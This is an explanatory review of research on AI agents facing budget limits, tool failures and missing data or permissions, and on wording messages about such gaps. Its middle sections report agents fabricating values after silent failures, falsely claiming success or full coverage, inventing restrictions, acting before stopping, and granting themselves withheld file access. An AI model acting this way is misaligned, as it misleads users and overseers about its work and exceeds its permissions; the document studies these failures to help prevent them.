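A running count of the remaining budget might help an agent plan, or it might make the agent hurry. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave such a count to agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. Each agent could make up to 100 searches and open up to 100 pages. After every tool call, the software showed the agent how many of each it had used and had left.

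Accuracy rose in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of questions, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points, though some of these gains are within the variation between repeated runs. Without the count, the agents tended to stop too early. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro without the count used an average of about 14 of its 100 allowed searches and answered 12.6 percent of the questions correctly. With the count and a limit of 10 searches, it answered 12.8 percent correctly at 31 percent lower cost. With the same limit but no count, it searched slightly less and answered 10.3 percent correctly.

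The count may not explain all of the improvement, because the software also advised the agents on how to use budgets of different sizes. The results also don't rule out that agents rushed their last few searches, since average accuracy could rise even if they did. However, a short allowance need not do much harm. In *AgentTime*, Astra scored higher with the longest requested period than with the shortest on only 23 percent of tasks.

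Developers have begun building such counts into their products. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a countdown of remaining tokens that Claude sees throughout a job, covering its reasoning, tool calls, tool results and output. The budget is advisory. Its stated aim, which is not a measured result, is to help the model set priorities and finish gracefully. Anthropic also has a separate, firm cap on the cost of a session. The platform adds up the cost itself, pauses the session when the total reaches the cap, and records "budget_reached" as the reason. The files and conversation remain, so the customer can raise the cap and continue the work.

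### Which figures should come from measurement

An agent can reliably pass on a reading that the software has given it. It can also say roughly whether a job is likely to take minutes or hours. Exact figures should come from elsewhere, as in these invented messages:

| Message to the user | Source of the figure |
|---|---|
| "I have been working for 40 minutes." | A timer outside the model |
| "This has cost 3 pounds so far." | The platform's record of charges |
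| "These seat numbers are an hour old." | The time of the lookup |
| "Jobs like this usually take 5 to 20 minutes." | Past running times on the same system |
| "I may not finish within the budget." | Spending compared with progress, and the model's own judgement at regular checks |

Only in budget warnings does the model's judgement add to what a meter can show, because the model may detect that its approach is failing while plenty of money remains. The software should prompt the model for that judgement at intervals and should not present a lack of warnings as a guarantee that the task will be finished.

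Records of past running times need to be updated whenever the model or its speed changes. In an early test for *AgentTime*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both forecast around an hour and a half for most programming jobs, whatever their length. On average, GPT-5.5 finished in 17.5 minutes and Opus 4.8 in 85. Opus 4.8's forecasts looked well calibrated only because its usual guess happened to be close to its usual running time.

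## Do AI agents report missing data, tools and permissions?

An agent usually finds out that data, a tool or a permission is missing when it calls a tool and does not get what it needs. Whether it tells the user depends heavily on what the tool returns. In a signalled failure, the tool returns an error message, such as a timeout or "access denied". In an unsignalled failure, the tool reports success but returns nothing usable, such as an empty list or a blanked-out value.

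*SilentProbe* (2026) found that commercial services that agents use as tools can also fail without reporting an error. One has a job-type filter that accepts "part_time" and "fellowship", but a search for "internship" returns no rows and a success code. An agent could easily conclude that there are no internships. In a test of five services, altered requests failed silently 21 times, always where the service described its rules only in prose and not in a formal format that software could check requests against.

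### Errors and false successes

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,024 test items about fictional company systems that hold bank accounts, stock records, medical results and similar data. Each item asks for an exact value that the model can get only from a tool. The software forces the model to call the tool, which fails in one of eight ways no matter how often the model retries. The right response is always to report the failure.

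A larger model then gives each response one of four labels. Suppose a user asks for a bank balance, and the tool reports success but returns the unreadable value "#Zx!!".

| Label | Example | Why it gets this label |
|---|---|---|
| Honest report | "The account service returned an unreadable value, so I cannot give you the balance." | It gives no value and states the real reason |
| Unfaithful refusal | "I am not able to access account balances." | It gives no value, but the reason is false, because the tool exists to look up balances |
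| Hedged answer | "The balance appears to be #Zx!!, though this may be corrupted." | It gives a value with a warning |
| Fabrication | "The current balance is $4,182.30." | It gives a value without a warning |

A response also counts as fabrication if it gives the unusable text as the answer, as in "The current balance is #Zx!!" The dishonest rate includes both fabrications and unfaithful refusals, judged by what the response says and not by intent. The main analysis covers the 688 items where the tool's description includes the requested value, because in the others a refusal that blames the tool's limits may be true.

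Gemini 2.5 Flash gave dishonest responses to 97 of these items (14.1 percent) when a short prompt instructed it to base its answer on the tool's result. All but one of those responses were fabrications.

| What the tool returned | Status it reported | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | Error | 0% |
| Timeout | Error | 0% |
| The word "REDACTED" in place of the value | Success | 45.3% |
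| Unreadable text in place of the value | Success | 23.3% |
| Out-of-date information or an unavailable value | Success | 18.6% |
| A response without the necessary field | Success | 14.0% |
| No data | Success | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | Success | 3.5% |

Sethi and colleagues found that the model was dishonest most often when some text appeared in place of the missing value, and least often when the value was visibly absent. Warnings were very rare, and only one of the 5,111 responses across the experiments was hedged.

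The 14.1 percent average depends on the mix of failures in the benchmark. A quarter of the items had signalled failures, and the dishonesty rate on the rest was 18.8 percent. A company whose tools usually return clear errors would therefore see fewer fabrications than one whose tools often return blanks, even with the same model.

The prompt also affected the dishonest rate, which was 10.2 percent without the instruction to rely on the tool's result. Sethi and colleagues also tried the prompts that come with three frameworks (software kits for building agents). The rates were 12.1 percent with smolagents, 13.4 percent with LlamaIndex and 24.7 percent with CrewAI, although the LlamaIndex and CrewAI figures came from a slightly different procedure. None of the nine frameworks they examined tells the model what to do when a tool fails.

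### A total from half the rows

In those tests the model had no way to get the value, but real agents can often try again or find another source. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 multi-step tasks using real files, databases and a local web server. They introduced one of nine faults at a known point in each run, designed another route to the answer, and compared the agent's final answer with the correct one. Fabrication here means stating a wrong or unsupported answer as fact, and honest failure means reporting that the data are unavailable or giving no result.

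| Fault | Correct | Honest failure | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data with no error | 39.5% | 22.2% | 38.3% |
| Malformed data | 55.6% | 28.1% | 16.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 78.1% | 15.3% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 53.4% | 13.2% |
| Not found | 58.6% | 30.3% | 11.1% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 38.6% | 6.1% |
| All 2,100 runs with faults | 45.6% | 37.1% | 17.3% |

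In one run with partial data, the agent had to add up a company's revenue, but the tool returned only half the rows and no error. The agent added those rows correctly and reported $32,000 as the total "across all rows", about a third below the true figure of $48,750. It might have discovered that rows were missing by asking the database for a row count and comparing that with the number it had received.

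Kaynar and colleagues found that, on lasting faults, agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0 percent of runs, compared with 20.7 percent for agents that repeated it at most once. This is evidence against one explanation they considered, that agents fabricate because they run out of options after repeated failures. When data were partial or malformed, the agents rarely repeated the call, which suggests that they had accepted the data as valid.

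Another experiment changed only what the tool returned at the point of failure. The fabrication rate was 35.2 percent with partial data, 19.8 percent with a valid but empty result and 16.0 percent with a denial. The 38.3 percent in the main results probably understates the problem, because in about a third of those runs the fault never took effect or had nothing to remove.

This finding is consistent with the low rate that Sethi and colleagues report for responses cut off before the value. In their test the requested value was visibly missing, while half a sales table looks like a complete but smaller one.

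The agents in the second study also fabricated after some signalled failures, including 14.7 percent of timeouts, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash fabricated after none. The second study's tasks were longer, and it counted ordinary mistakes on the alternative route as fabrication. Fabrication rates varied widely between agents. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, fabricated in 25.9 percent of runs and DeepSeek-V4 in 5.5 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated in 19.0 percent of runs, so an agent that recovers well from faults may still report its failures badly.

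*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes an agent whose download tool was unavailable. Instead of reporting this, the agent invented the file's contents, saved them locally and told the user it had succeeded.

### Denied access and blanked-out values

Agents reported the problem honestly in 78.1 percent of the runs where the operating system denied them permission, but in the other benchmark, a value redacted for lack of permission produced the highest rate of dishonesty. The two benchmarks signaled the lack of permission differently. The operating system refused to open the file and returned an error with no data, which is hard to mistake for an answer. The redacted response had a success status and put a word in the field where the model expected a balance or a blood test result.

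The 45.3 percent figure combines responses that invented a value with responses that merely passed on the placeholder. An invented balance could deceive a customer, while "Your balance is REDACTED" would be puzzling but probably not deceptive. Both fail as disclosures because the user doesn't learn that permission is missing or who could grant it.

Even after a plain denial, 15.3 percent of runs ended in fabrication. Kaynar and colleagues reduced this to about 6 percent by adding an instruction to report unavailable data and never invent a value.

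In another experiment, the agents could change the file permissions themselves, which the main experiment had blocked. DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers rose from 9.7 to 81.9 percent, and the paper counts this as successful recovery. In an office, however, the agent might have given itself access that somebody had deliberately withheld. A user who saw only the correct answer would not know that access had been restricted.

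Agents can also make the opposite error and blame a restriction that does not exist. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) tests for this with 12 simulated business tools whose descriptions contain no privacy or authorisation rules, so a model that cites such a rule has made it up. Sethi and colleagues found few of these refusals, with one among the 688 responses under the main prompt and 12 under the prompt that did not mention tool results. Such refusals are also hard to identify. When the tool did not offer the requested value, the judging model labelled some true explanations as false, and a human annotator who checked ten of these labels rejected them all. A user who reads "I can't access that" has even less information than the judging model for deciding whether the restriction is real.

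### Getting the failure into the answer

Sethi and colleagues prevented most fabrications in their benchmark by adding an instruction that the model must begin its response with a status line, "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED". The dishonest rate fell from 14.1 to 0.87 percent (6 of the 688 items), with 92 responses improving and one getting worse. An instruction to check the result, without a status line, reduced the rate only to 6.5 percent. Replacing the instruction to rely on the tool with one to verify its output reduced it to 4.5 percent.

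Their explanation is that the status line gives the model something acceptable to write instead of an answer. That is plausible, but the instruction also lists most of the failures in the benchmark, including redacted placeholders, unreadable text and empty results, and this may account for part of the improvement. Every tool call in the benchmark failed, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have scored perfectly. The result therefore does not show how often the status line would make a model reject good data, which a company should measure before adopting it.

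The line is still useful because ordinary software can read it. When the model declared a failure, the judge rated the rest of the response honest more than 99 percent of the time. When the model omitted the line, 46 to 49 percent of its responses were fabrications, so software could hold back any answer without it. The instruction also worked with the frameworks' own prompts, though less well. With CrewAI's, the dishonest rate on the eight subject areas reserved for the final test fell from 28.3 to 6.1 percent.

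A status line will probably help much less with partial data, because the model has to detect that something is missing before it can write "FAILED". Similarly, the honesty instruction that Kaynar and colleagues tested reduced fabrication from 17.3 to 13.7 percent overall but did not help with partial data, where the rate went from 38 to 40 percent.

Adding a monitor that combined a stronger model with programs that compared the answer with the tools' output reduced fabrication to 10.8 percent overall, but only to 32.1 percent with partial data. A program that recalculates the revenue total from the rows the agent received will get $32,000 again, so this check doesn't reveal that rows are missing. Without the agents' written reasoning, fabrication with partial data rose from 38 to 52 percent.

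The tool is often the only part of the system that can supply the missing fact. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes a search that matches 4,772 documents in an archive. The tool returns at most 20 of them, under the heading "Found 20 document(s)". Neither the agent nor a second model checking its answer can tell that thousands more exist. When the researchers added such missing information to tool results, unsupported claims about search coverage, totals and estimated values fell by 62 to 92 percentage points. But agents still used document numbers as scan numbers, even when labels named the numbering system.

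This makes whoever builds the tool partly responsible for disclosure. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) includes this responsibility in its definition by counting an incomplete result as a silent failure only if the agent or user does not get adequate notice of the limitation.

A warning may not stop an agent from reporting a plausible but suspect number. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), software attached warnings to suspect results, including counts from a catalogue search. Agents still reported the suspect count in 64.4 percent of the runs that got a warning. The paper instead has the harness, the software that runs the agent's tool calls, check every result and decide what happens to one that fails. If the harness returned an error in place of the number, the agent would have no suspect count to report. Sethi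 and colleagues similarly suggest turning unsignalled failures into signalled ones before they reach the model, although they have not tested this.

Search tools are harder to correct in this way. They return the closest passages they find, even if none answers the question. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) points out that such a tool cannot detect its own failure, so other software has to predict it. The paper also found that the wording of the tool's refusal affects whether the agent declines to answer.

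### Acting first and reporting later

Many agents take actions as well as look things up, and reporting a problem is worth much less after the agent has acted. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, some of which involved cancelling bookings or sending money. One task in each pair is workable, and the other has a single change that should make the agent stop, such as a missing tool. To pass the second task, the agent must explicitly refuse or ask a question, and must not already have taken the action that the change made wrong.

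The main score, paired accuracy, is the share of pairs in which the agent both acts on the workable task and stops on the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, which avoids the weakness of a benchmark where every tool fails. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score, 59.5 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4 percent, and the average was 45.7 percent.

Models handled missing tools best of the eight kinds of problem, with an average paired accuracy of 67 percent. They averaged about 56 percent when a tool failed during the task and 51 percent when the user's request left out a necessary detail. In the table, "stopped" counts only the pairs in which the model had acted correctly on the workable task.

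| Model | Missing tool: paired accuracy | Missing tool: stopped | Tool failure: paired accuracy | Tool failure: stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.7% | 100% | 49.2% | 60.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.0% | 100% | 66.3% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.4% | 77.8% | 76.1% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54.4% | 68.3% | 58.3% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 75.4% | 85.5% | 25.1% | 31.0% |
| Average of 17 models | 67% | 78% | 56% | 76% |

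Paired accuracy alone makes some models look worse at stopping than they are. GPT-5.2 passed only 58.3 percent of the tool-failure pairs, but whenever it had handled the workable version correctly, it also stopped on the version with the failed tool. DeepSeek V3.2 usually kept working instead of stopping. Each kind of problem had only 30 to 39 pairs, and each model attempted each task once, so small differences between models mean little.

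Liu and colleagues also classified the runs in which the agent should have stopped. The agent stopped correctly in 59.9 percent of them and went ahead without refusing in 19.7 percent. In another 17.8 percent, it did not take the critical action but did not clearly refuse or ask for help either. This does no damage, but the user may not find out that the job is unfinished or what is needed to finish it.

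In the remaining 2.6 percent, or 115 runs, the agent acted and then wrote as if it had held back. Liu and colleagues call this post-hoc abstention. In one case, a user asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next departure. The agent cancels the flight, then finds no suitable seat and reports that the rebooking failed. The report is accurate, but the traveller now has no flight. If the agent had looked for the seat first, it would have found the problem before cancelling the flight.

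Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In another case, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a tool for verifying a payment was missing and then transferred $500 anyway. Post-hoc abstention, or stopping only after acting, made up about one in ten of these two models' runs on tasks that involved changing something and where the agent should have stopped. In 74 percent of the failures where the problem emerged during the work, the agent had already received a tool result that revealed it, so a lack of information was often not the cause.

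### Newer models

Most of the models in these benchmarks are no longer their developers' best. Sethi and colleagues ran their full experiment only on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ran smaller checks on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and two open-weight OpenAI models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Kaynar and colleagues used two Llama 3.1 models, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. AgentAbstain included stronger models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

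None of the three benchmarks covers Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra, so their exact rates may not apply to agents now in use. By November 2026, Anthropic was recommending Opus 5.5 for most work and had just released Fable 5.2 for harder jobs, as Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*. OpenAI's competing model was GPT-6 Astra. Newer models do not necessarily stop more reliably. In AgentAbstain, later Claude and Gemini models were better at stopping than earlier ones, but later GPT-5 and DeepSeek models completed more tasks and stopped less reliably.

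Developers test for some of the same problems and publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test for "input hallucinations", such as claiming to have tools that nobody provided or inventing the content of missing inputs. Another page of the summary, *Section 4a*, reports "dramatic reductions" in these and in misleading claims about the model's own actions. Mashable's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) quotes a more modest claim of "moderate improvements" in hallucinated input for that model. AgentAbstain offers some independent support. In its missing-tool pairs, Opus 4.7 stopped on the version without the tool every time it had handled the workable version.

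Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the model is much less likely than its recent predecessors to take actions that are hard to reverse, and that the company's tests now include impossible tasks. Anthropic compared its own models on its own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

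Independent evidence on more recent models is less encouraging, though it concerns a slightly different problem. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, to review sets of files and say how they had scoped the review. Nothing was missing, and all the files fitted within the models' context windows. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared only in that file.

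Agents left at least one file uncovered in 67.9 percent of the 1,140 runs. In 80.4 percent of those incomplete reviews, they either claimed to have read everything or did not disclose the gap. The figure was 59 percent for Opus 5, the lowest of the 12, and 96 percent for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. Unlike the agent that added up half a table, these agents had records of which files they had opened, so better error messages would not have helped. A program could compare those records with the list of files and attach the result to the review. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file.

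## What should the message say, and how should it be worded?

An operator who learns that something is missing has to decide whether to use the result anyway, supply what is missing, or get the job done another way. To decide, the operator needs to know what is missing, which part of the result it affects and by how much, what the system did instead, and what they can do now.

### Nine months of invoices

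Suppose that a small firm asks an agent to reconcile a year's invoices, which means matching each supplier's invoice with a payment from the firm's bank account. The bank statements cover all twelve months, but the agent finds invoices only for January to September. It could send any of these invented messages:

| Kind | Message | What the owner still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Vague disclaimer | "This reconciliation may contain errors. Please check important results." | That anything is missing |
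| Bare error | "Error: invoices_october.csv not found." | Whether other months are missing, whether the agent did any of the work, and what to do next |
| Full message | "I found no invoices for October, November or December in the Invoices folder, so this reconciliation covers January to September only. It leaves £94,000 of payments unchecked, about 27 percent of the year's total. Of the 412 invoices I had, 397 match a payment and 15 do not. I have not estimated the missing months. If you add the three files, I can finish the year." | Why the files are missing |

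The vague disclaimer would be just as true if all twelve files were there, so it gives the owner no information about this job. The bare error is specific, but it describes a file rather than the accounts. An owner could reasonably conclude from it that only October is missing.

The size of the gap is often the hardest part to state. The agent can give a sum here only because it has bank statements for the whole year. Without them, the message should say only that three of the twelve months are missing, because a quarter of the months may not contain a quarter of the money. The agent could also project from the data it has, as long as the message labels the result as an estimate. For example, 15 unmatched invoices in nine months would be 20 in a year at the same rate.

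The full message doesn't include why the files are missing, because the agent can't determine the cause. They may be in another folder, nobody may have scanned them yet, or the agent may lack permission to see them. "I found no invoices in the Invoices folder" is therefore safer than "There are no invoices". When the system can identify the cause, the message should include it, since the remedy depends on it. The title of the reconciliation should also read "January to September", because people copy totals into other documents without the message.

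### What readers make of "I'm not sure"

Most experiments on wording concern general uncertainty, where the system expresses doubt without saying what it lacks. They are good evidence that people react to small changes in phrasing, but weaker evidence about the invoice message, because the nine months in that reconciliation may be entirely correct.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that few laypeople could answer from memory. Participants could use any resource, including a web search. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on only four of the questions. For two of these groups, a random half of the AI's answers opened with a hedge, which was first-person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

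| Group | Same answer as the AI | Correct answers | Wish to use the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |

Only the first-person group differed significantly from the group without hedges, but this is limited evidence that a system should always write "I". The two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy. When Kim and colleagues compared hedged and unhedged answers within each group, agreement fell more with the impersonal wording, from 84.7 to 70.9 percent, than with the first-person wording, where the drop from 79.5 to 73.4 percent was not significant.

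Because the hedges were placed at random, some cast doubt on correct answers. An impersonal hedge raised people's accuracy from 32.8 to 48.0 percent when the AI was wrong but lowered it from 94.8 to 83.1 percent when the AI was right. The first-person hedge helped less (43.6 to 52.0 percent) and did less harm (92.2 to 89.2 percent). A message that appears only when something is missing should do more good relative to the harm than a random hedge, if the system detects the shortage reliably.

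Kim and colleagues also asked participants why they thought the system had expressed uncertainty. Of the 186 who had seen hedges, 102 thought that the system could not answer that particular question, for example because it had found nothing or had found conflicting sources. A few suspected that it was avoiding liability or was not allowed to give medical advice. The experimenters had inserted the hedges at random, so participants had invented these shortages of data and permission. This is probably the study's best argument for stating the cause of uncertainty when there is one.

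The pronoun also affected where people put the blame. In the first-person group, 20.7 percent attributed the doubt to the AI's limitations, compared with 7.4 percent in the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed the sources or the difficulty of the question. A message about a resource limit can therefore use the first person when the problem is with the agent's work ("I ran out of time before checking December") and impersonal wording when the problem is with the folder ("The October file is missing").

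First-person hedges made people less keen to use the system but hardly changed their beliefs about its trustworthiness. Developers could also soften the message with reassurance about how capable the system usually is. The University at Buffalo School of Management's *Building trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes an experiment on this kind of framing, in which people read about imagined situations. They were more forgiving of a small mistake when the AI had a reputation for competence, but positive framing could not restore trust after a major one. Reassurance might therefore do little harm in a message about one missing receipt, but it would mostly distract from the gap if a quarter of the year were missing.

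### A warning the reader can act on

A system's answer does not automatically convey the system's own estimate of how likely it is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people each read 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o and estimated the probability that each was right. The estimates were scored by how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, which guessing would achieve 50 percent of the time. The right answer ranked higher in 75 to 78 percent of pairs using the models' internal probabilities, but in 59 to 60 percent using the estimates of people who read the models' ordinary explanations.

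In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and readers were more confident when the wording was surer. In the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because few of them knew enough to do better than the model. When participants across the multiple-choice experiments overruled the model, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 percent of the same questions.

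Participants in the medical experiment could search the web, and first-person hedges were associated with better answers there. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence information did not improve decisions, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. The studies differ in many ways, but together they suggest that a warning improves decisions mainly when the reader has another way to get the answer. The owner of the firm can get it by adding the missing files, so the last sentence of the full message may be the most useful.

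Older research on health and safety warnings supports the same conclusion. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 127 papers on messages that try to frighten people into acting. These messages generally worked, and they worked better when they explained how to respond.

### Showing a limit by movement

Someone who sees a robot stop with its gripper on a cup can't tell whether the cup is too heavy, the battery is flat or the robot is waiting for permission. In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) devised a way for a robot to show by its movements what it is trying to do and why it can't. These movements come closer to identifying a specific limit than the hedges tested in experiments do.

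The software starts with the movement the gripper would have made if the task had gone well. It keeps the gripper where it is and searches for a smooth motion that moves the elbow, shoulder and base in that direction. Motions score higher if they go in the right direction and are large enough to notice. With the heavy cup, the robot's elbow rises while its gripper stays on the cup. The robot then returns to its starting pose more slowly and repeats the attempt twice, because participants in two earlier tests of 60 people each found a quick attempt, made three times, clearest.

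In the main experiment, 120 people watched videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks, such as lifting a cup or opening a locked cabinet. Half saw the new movements, and half saw the robot repeatedly approach the object and back away. With the new movements, 95 percent identified the goal, compared with 60 percent for the repeated failures. The cause was harder to convey. When participants ranked five possible causes, the true one had an average rank of 1.98 with the new movements and 3.02 with the repeated failures. One alternative, that the robot was not strong enough, was nearly the same as the true cause, which partly explains why the average was not closer to 1.

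After comparing both versions of the robot, participants rated the expressive one as more trustworthy and were more willing to help it and work with it again. But the experiment did not include a robot that announced "This cabinet is locked", which might have done even better. The method also works only when the gripper can't move an object as intended. Kwon and colleagues point out that it can't express a problem with perception, and a missing map or a patient's refusal would be hard to mime. For most resource limits, movement can at best draw attention to a written or spoken message.

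### Numbers or words

According to research that *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) summarises, people often find phrases such as "likely" more natural than numbers, but numbers are more precise and less ambiguous. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) collects the figures that people attach to such phrases. In one early study, the average for "likely" was 72 percent. In another, the middle half of the answers ran from 55 to 85 percent, so a quarter of people may have taken the word to mean little more than an even chance.

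People's average interpretation of a probability expression is more stable than individual interpretations. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes a synthesis of 20 studies and 52 expressions, in which different populations broadly agreed on what most of the expressions meant. The main exception was "possible". The paper still lists it with "very likely", "likely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" as the five expressions with enough overlap to support standard scales in medicine and intelligence work. Including "possible" is a little surprising given the disagreement over its meaning, and designers could leave it out to make their messages clearer.

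Wording can strongly affect how much people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that 4 percent of people relied on an answer introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 percent with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68 percent with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96 percent with "I am certain it's". All the reported percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the gap between "pretty" and "fairly" may be noise, but the gap between 4 and 96 percent is too large to be. Yet participants in the medical experiment agreed with more than 70 percent of hedged answers, which came with an explanation and links. Hedging seems to reduce reliance much less when a persuasive paragraph follows it.

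Much of a message about a resource limit can be given as counts, such as "nine of twelve months" or "£94,000 unchecked", which need no probability. Replacing them with "mostly complete" would lose information. The choice between numbers and words matters for estimates, such as the chance that the missing invoices will change the firm's tax bill. Kim and colleagues note that even experts often misread numerical expressions of uncertainty, so a phrase with a figure beside it, such as "likely (about 70 percent)", is a reasonable compromise.

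Software should probably choose probability phrases from a fixed table. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* reports earlier work in which language models interpreted probability words much as people do, but their prior beliefs about a statement distorted their interpretations. A model that chooses its own wording might write "likely" because a claim sounds plausible rather than because the evidence supports it.

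### How much detail

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) varied how much information an AI gave about its strengths and weaknesses. The 272 participants used facts such as a person's age, job and education to judge whether that person earned more than 80,000 dollars a year. After 10 practice cases, they made 40 judgements for a bonus and learned after each one whether they were right. The AI was right on 32 of the 40.

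| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| The prediction, after an introduction stating that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| The prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The prediction, its overall accuracy and its accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the groups that received a figure for each case did significantly better than people working alone, by about one or two cases in 40. The information about similar people came from a second model, which Behzad and colleagues trained to predict the first model's mistakes. They suggest that this information helped people judge when to trust the AI slightly better than the confidence figure did, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how they responded to the AI's wrong predictions.

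Figures for each case can also mislead. Behzad and colleagues gave half of the AI's mistakes a high figure and half a low one. Compared with people who saw only the predictions, those who saw either kind of figure followed the AI's mistakes less often when the figure was low, but more often when it was high. A precise message about a resource limit carries the same risk. If the agent finds files for all twelve months but one is cut off halfway, "All twelve months reconciled" may do more harm than saying nothing about coverage.

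The second model was a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions about each person, with 517 nodes in its full version. The researchers considered showing participants the tree or the path through it, but thought this could overwhelm them, so they showed a single percentage instead. They did not test that decision, but they cite earlier work in which people given too much information about a model followed both its correct and its incorrect advice more often.

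A longer message can also raise readers' confidence without good reason. Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of explanations from a bare hedge of about 9 words to a long version with a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5. Longer explanations made readers more confident in the answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The full invoice message has about 65 words, and that length might make the reconciliation look more reliable than it is. The effect may differ, though, because the extra words in the experiment mostly supported an answer, while those in the invoice message describe a gap. Naming the missing months in the first sentence is an easy precaution, and a list of file names can go behind a link.

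The subject of the detail may matter more than the amount. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, asked 418 people in the UK to assess 15 predictions by an AI that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Participants first read one of five introductions. Four introductions ranged from no examples to a pair showing one confident and one unconfident prediction. The fifth added the specific limitation that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction.

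Of the five, only the introduction with the limitation reliably affected how closely people's ratings of individual predictions matched the AI's performance. The limitation, sensitivity to blurred photographs, is close to a shortage of good data, so this result applies here better than most. But the introduction described the problem only in general and did not flag the photographs it had affected. Which 15 cases people saw also explained much more of the variation than the introduction did.

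### Do people ignore routine disclaimers?

Chatbots commonly show a line such as "AI can make mistakes" under every answer, and people often object that nobody reads it. Zhou and colleagues compared such a line with fuller warnings in an experiment on health information with 500 people. One group saw only the generic disclaimer, in a simulated chatbot. Four other groups first read a series of cards on either general or health-specific risks of language models, with or without an explanation of how the models produce those risks.

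People who read the cards trusted the AI moderately less for health information, by about 0.45 of a standard deviation. Health-specific cards lowered trust further. But the cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on the AI. People who knew more about AI were more confident with the cards than with the disclaimer alone, and people less inclined to analytical thinking were less confident. The experiment measured attitudes, so it can't show whether anyone's choices improved.

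This gives the objection some support, because the generic line left people more trusting than the cards did. It doesn't show that people ignored the line, since there was no group without it for comparison. Each card also stayed on screen for five seconds before participants could rate its importance, and they then wrote a short reflection. Part of the cards' effect may come from this effort rather than their content, and a user with 30 answers to read won't make that effort for each one.

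However, Zhou and colleagues cite work in which persistent disclaimers reduced over-reliance, though the effects of such measures varied with the task and the user. In the skin-cancer experiment, a single explanation at the start affected ratings of the cases that followed. People given the blanket statement that the income predictor was right 80 percent of the time followed it more often than people who saw only its predictions, but their scores were almost the same.

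Even if everyone reads a general disclaimer, it can't help the owner tell the nine-month reconciliation from the complete one, because it is identical on both. At best it makes people a little more cautious about everything, including results that deserve their trust. A specific message can avoid this if it appears only when something is missing. The agent should not send one for every trivial gap, such as a duplicate receipt it could not open, because that would have the same effect as the general disclaimer.

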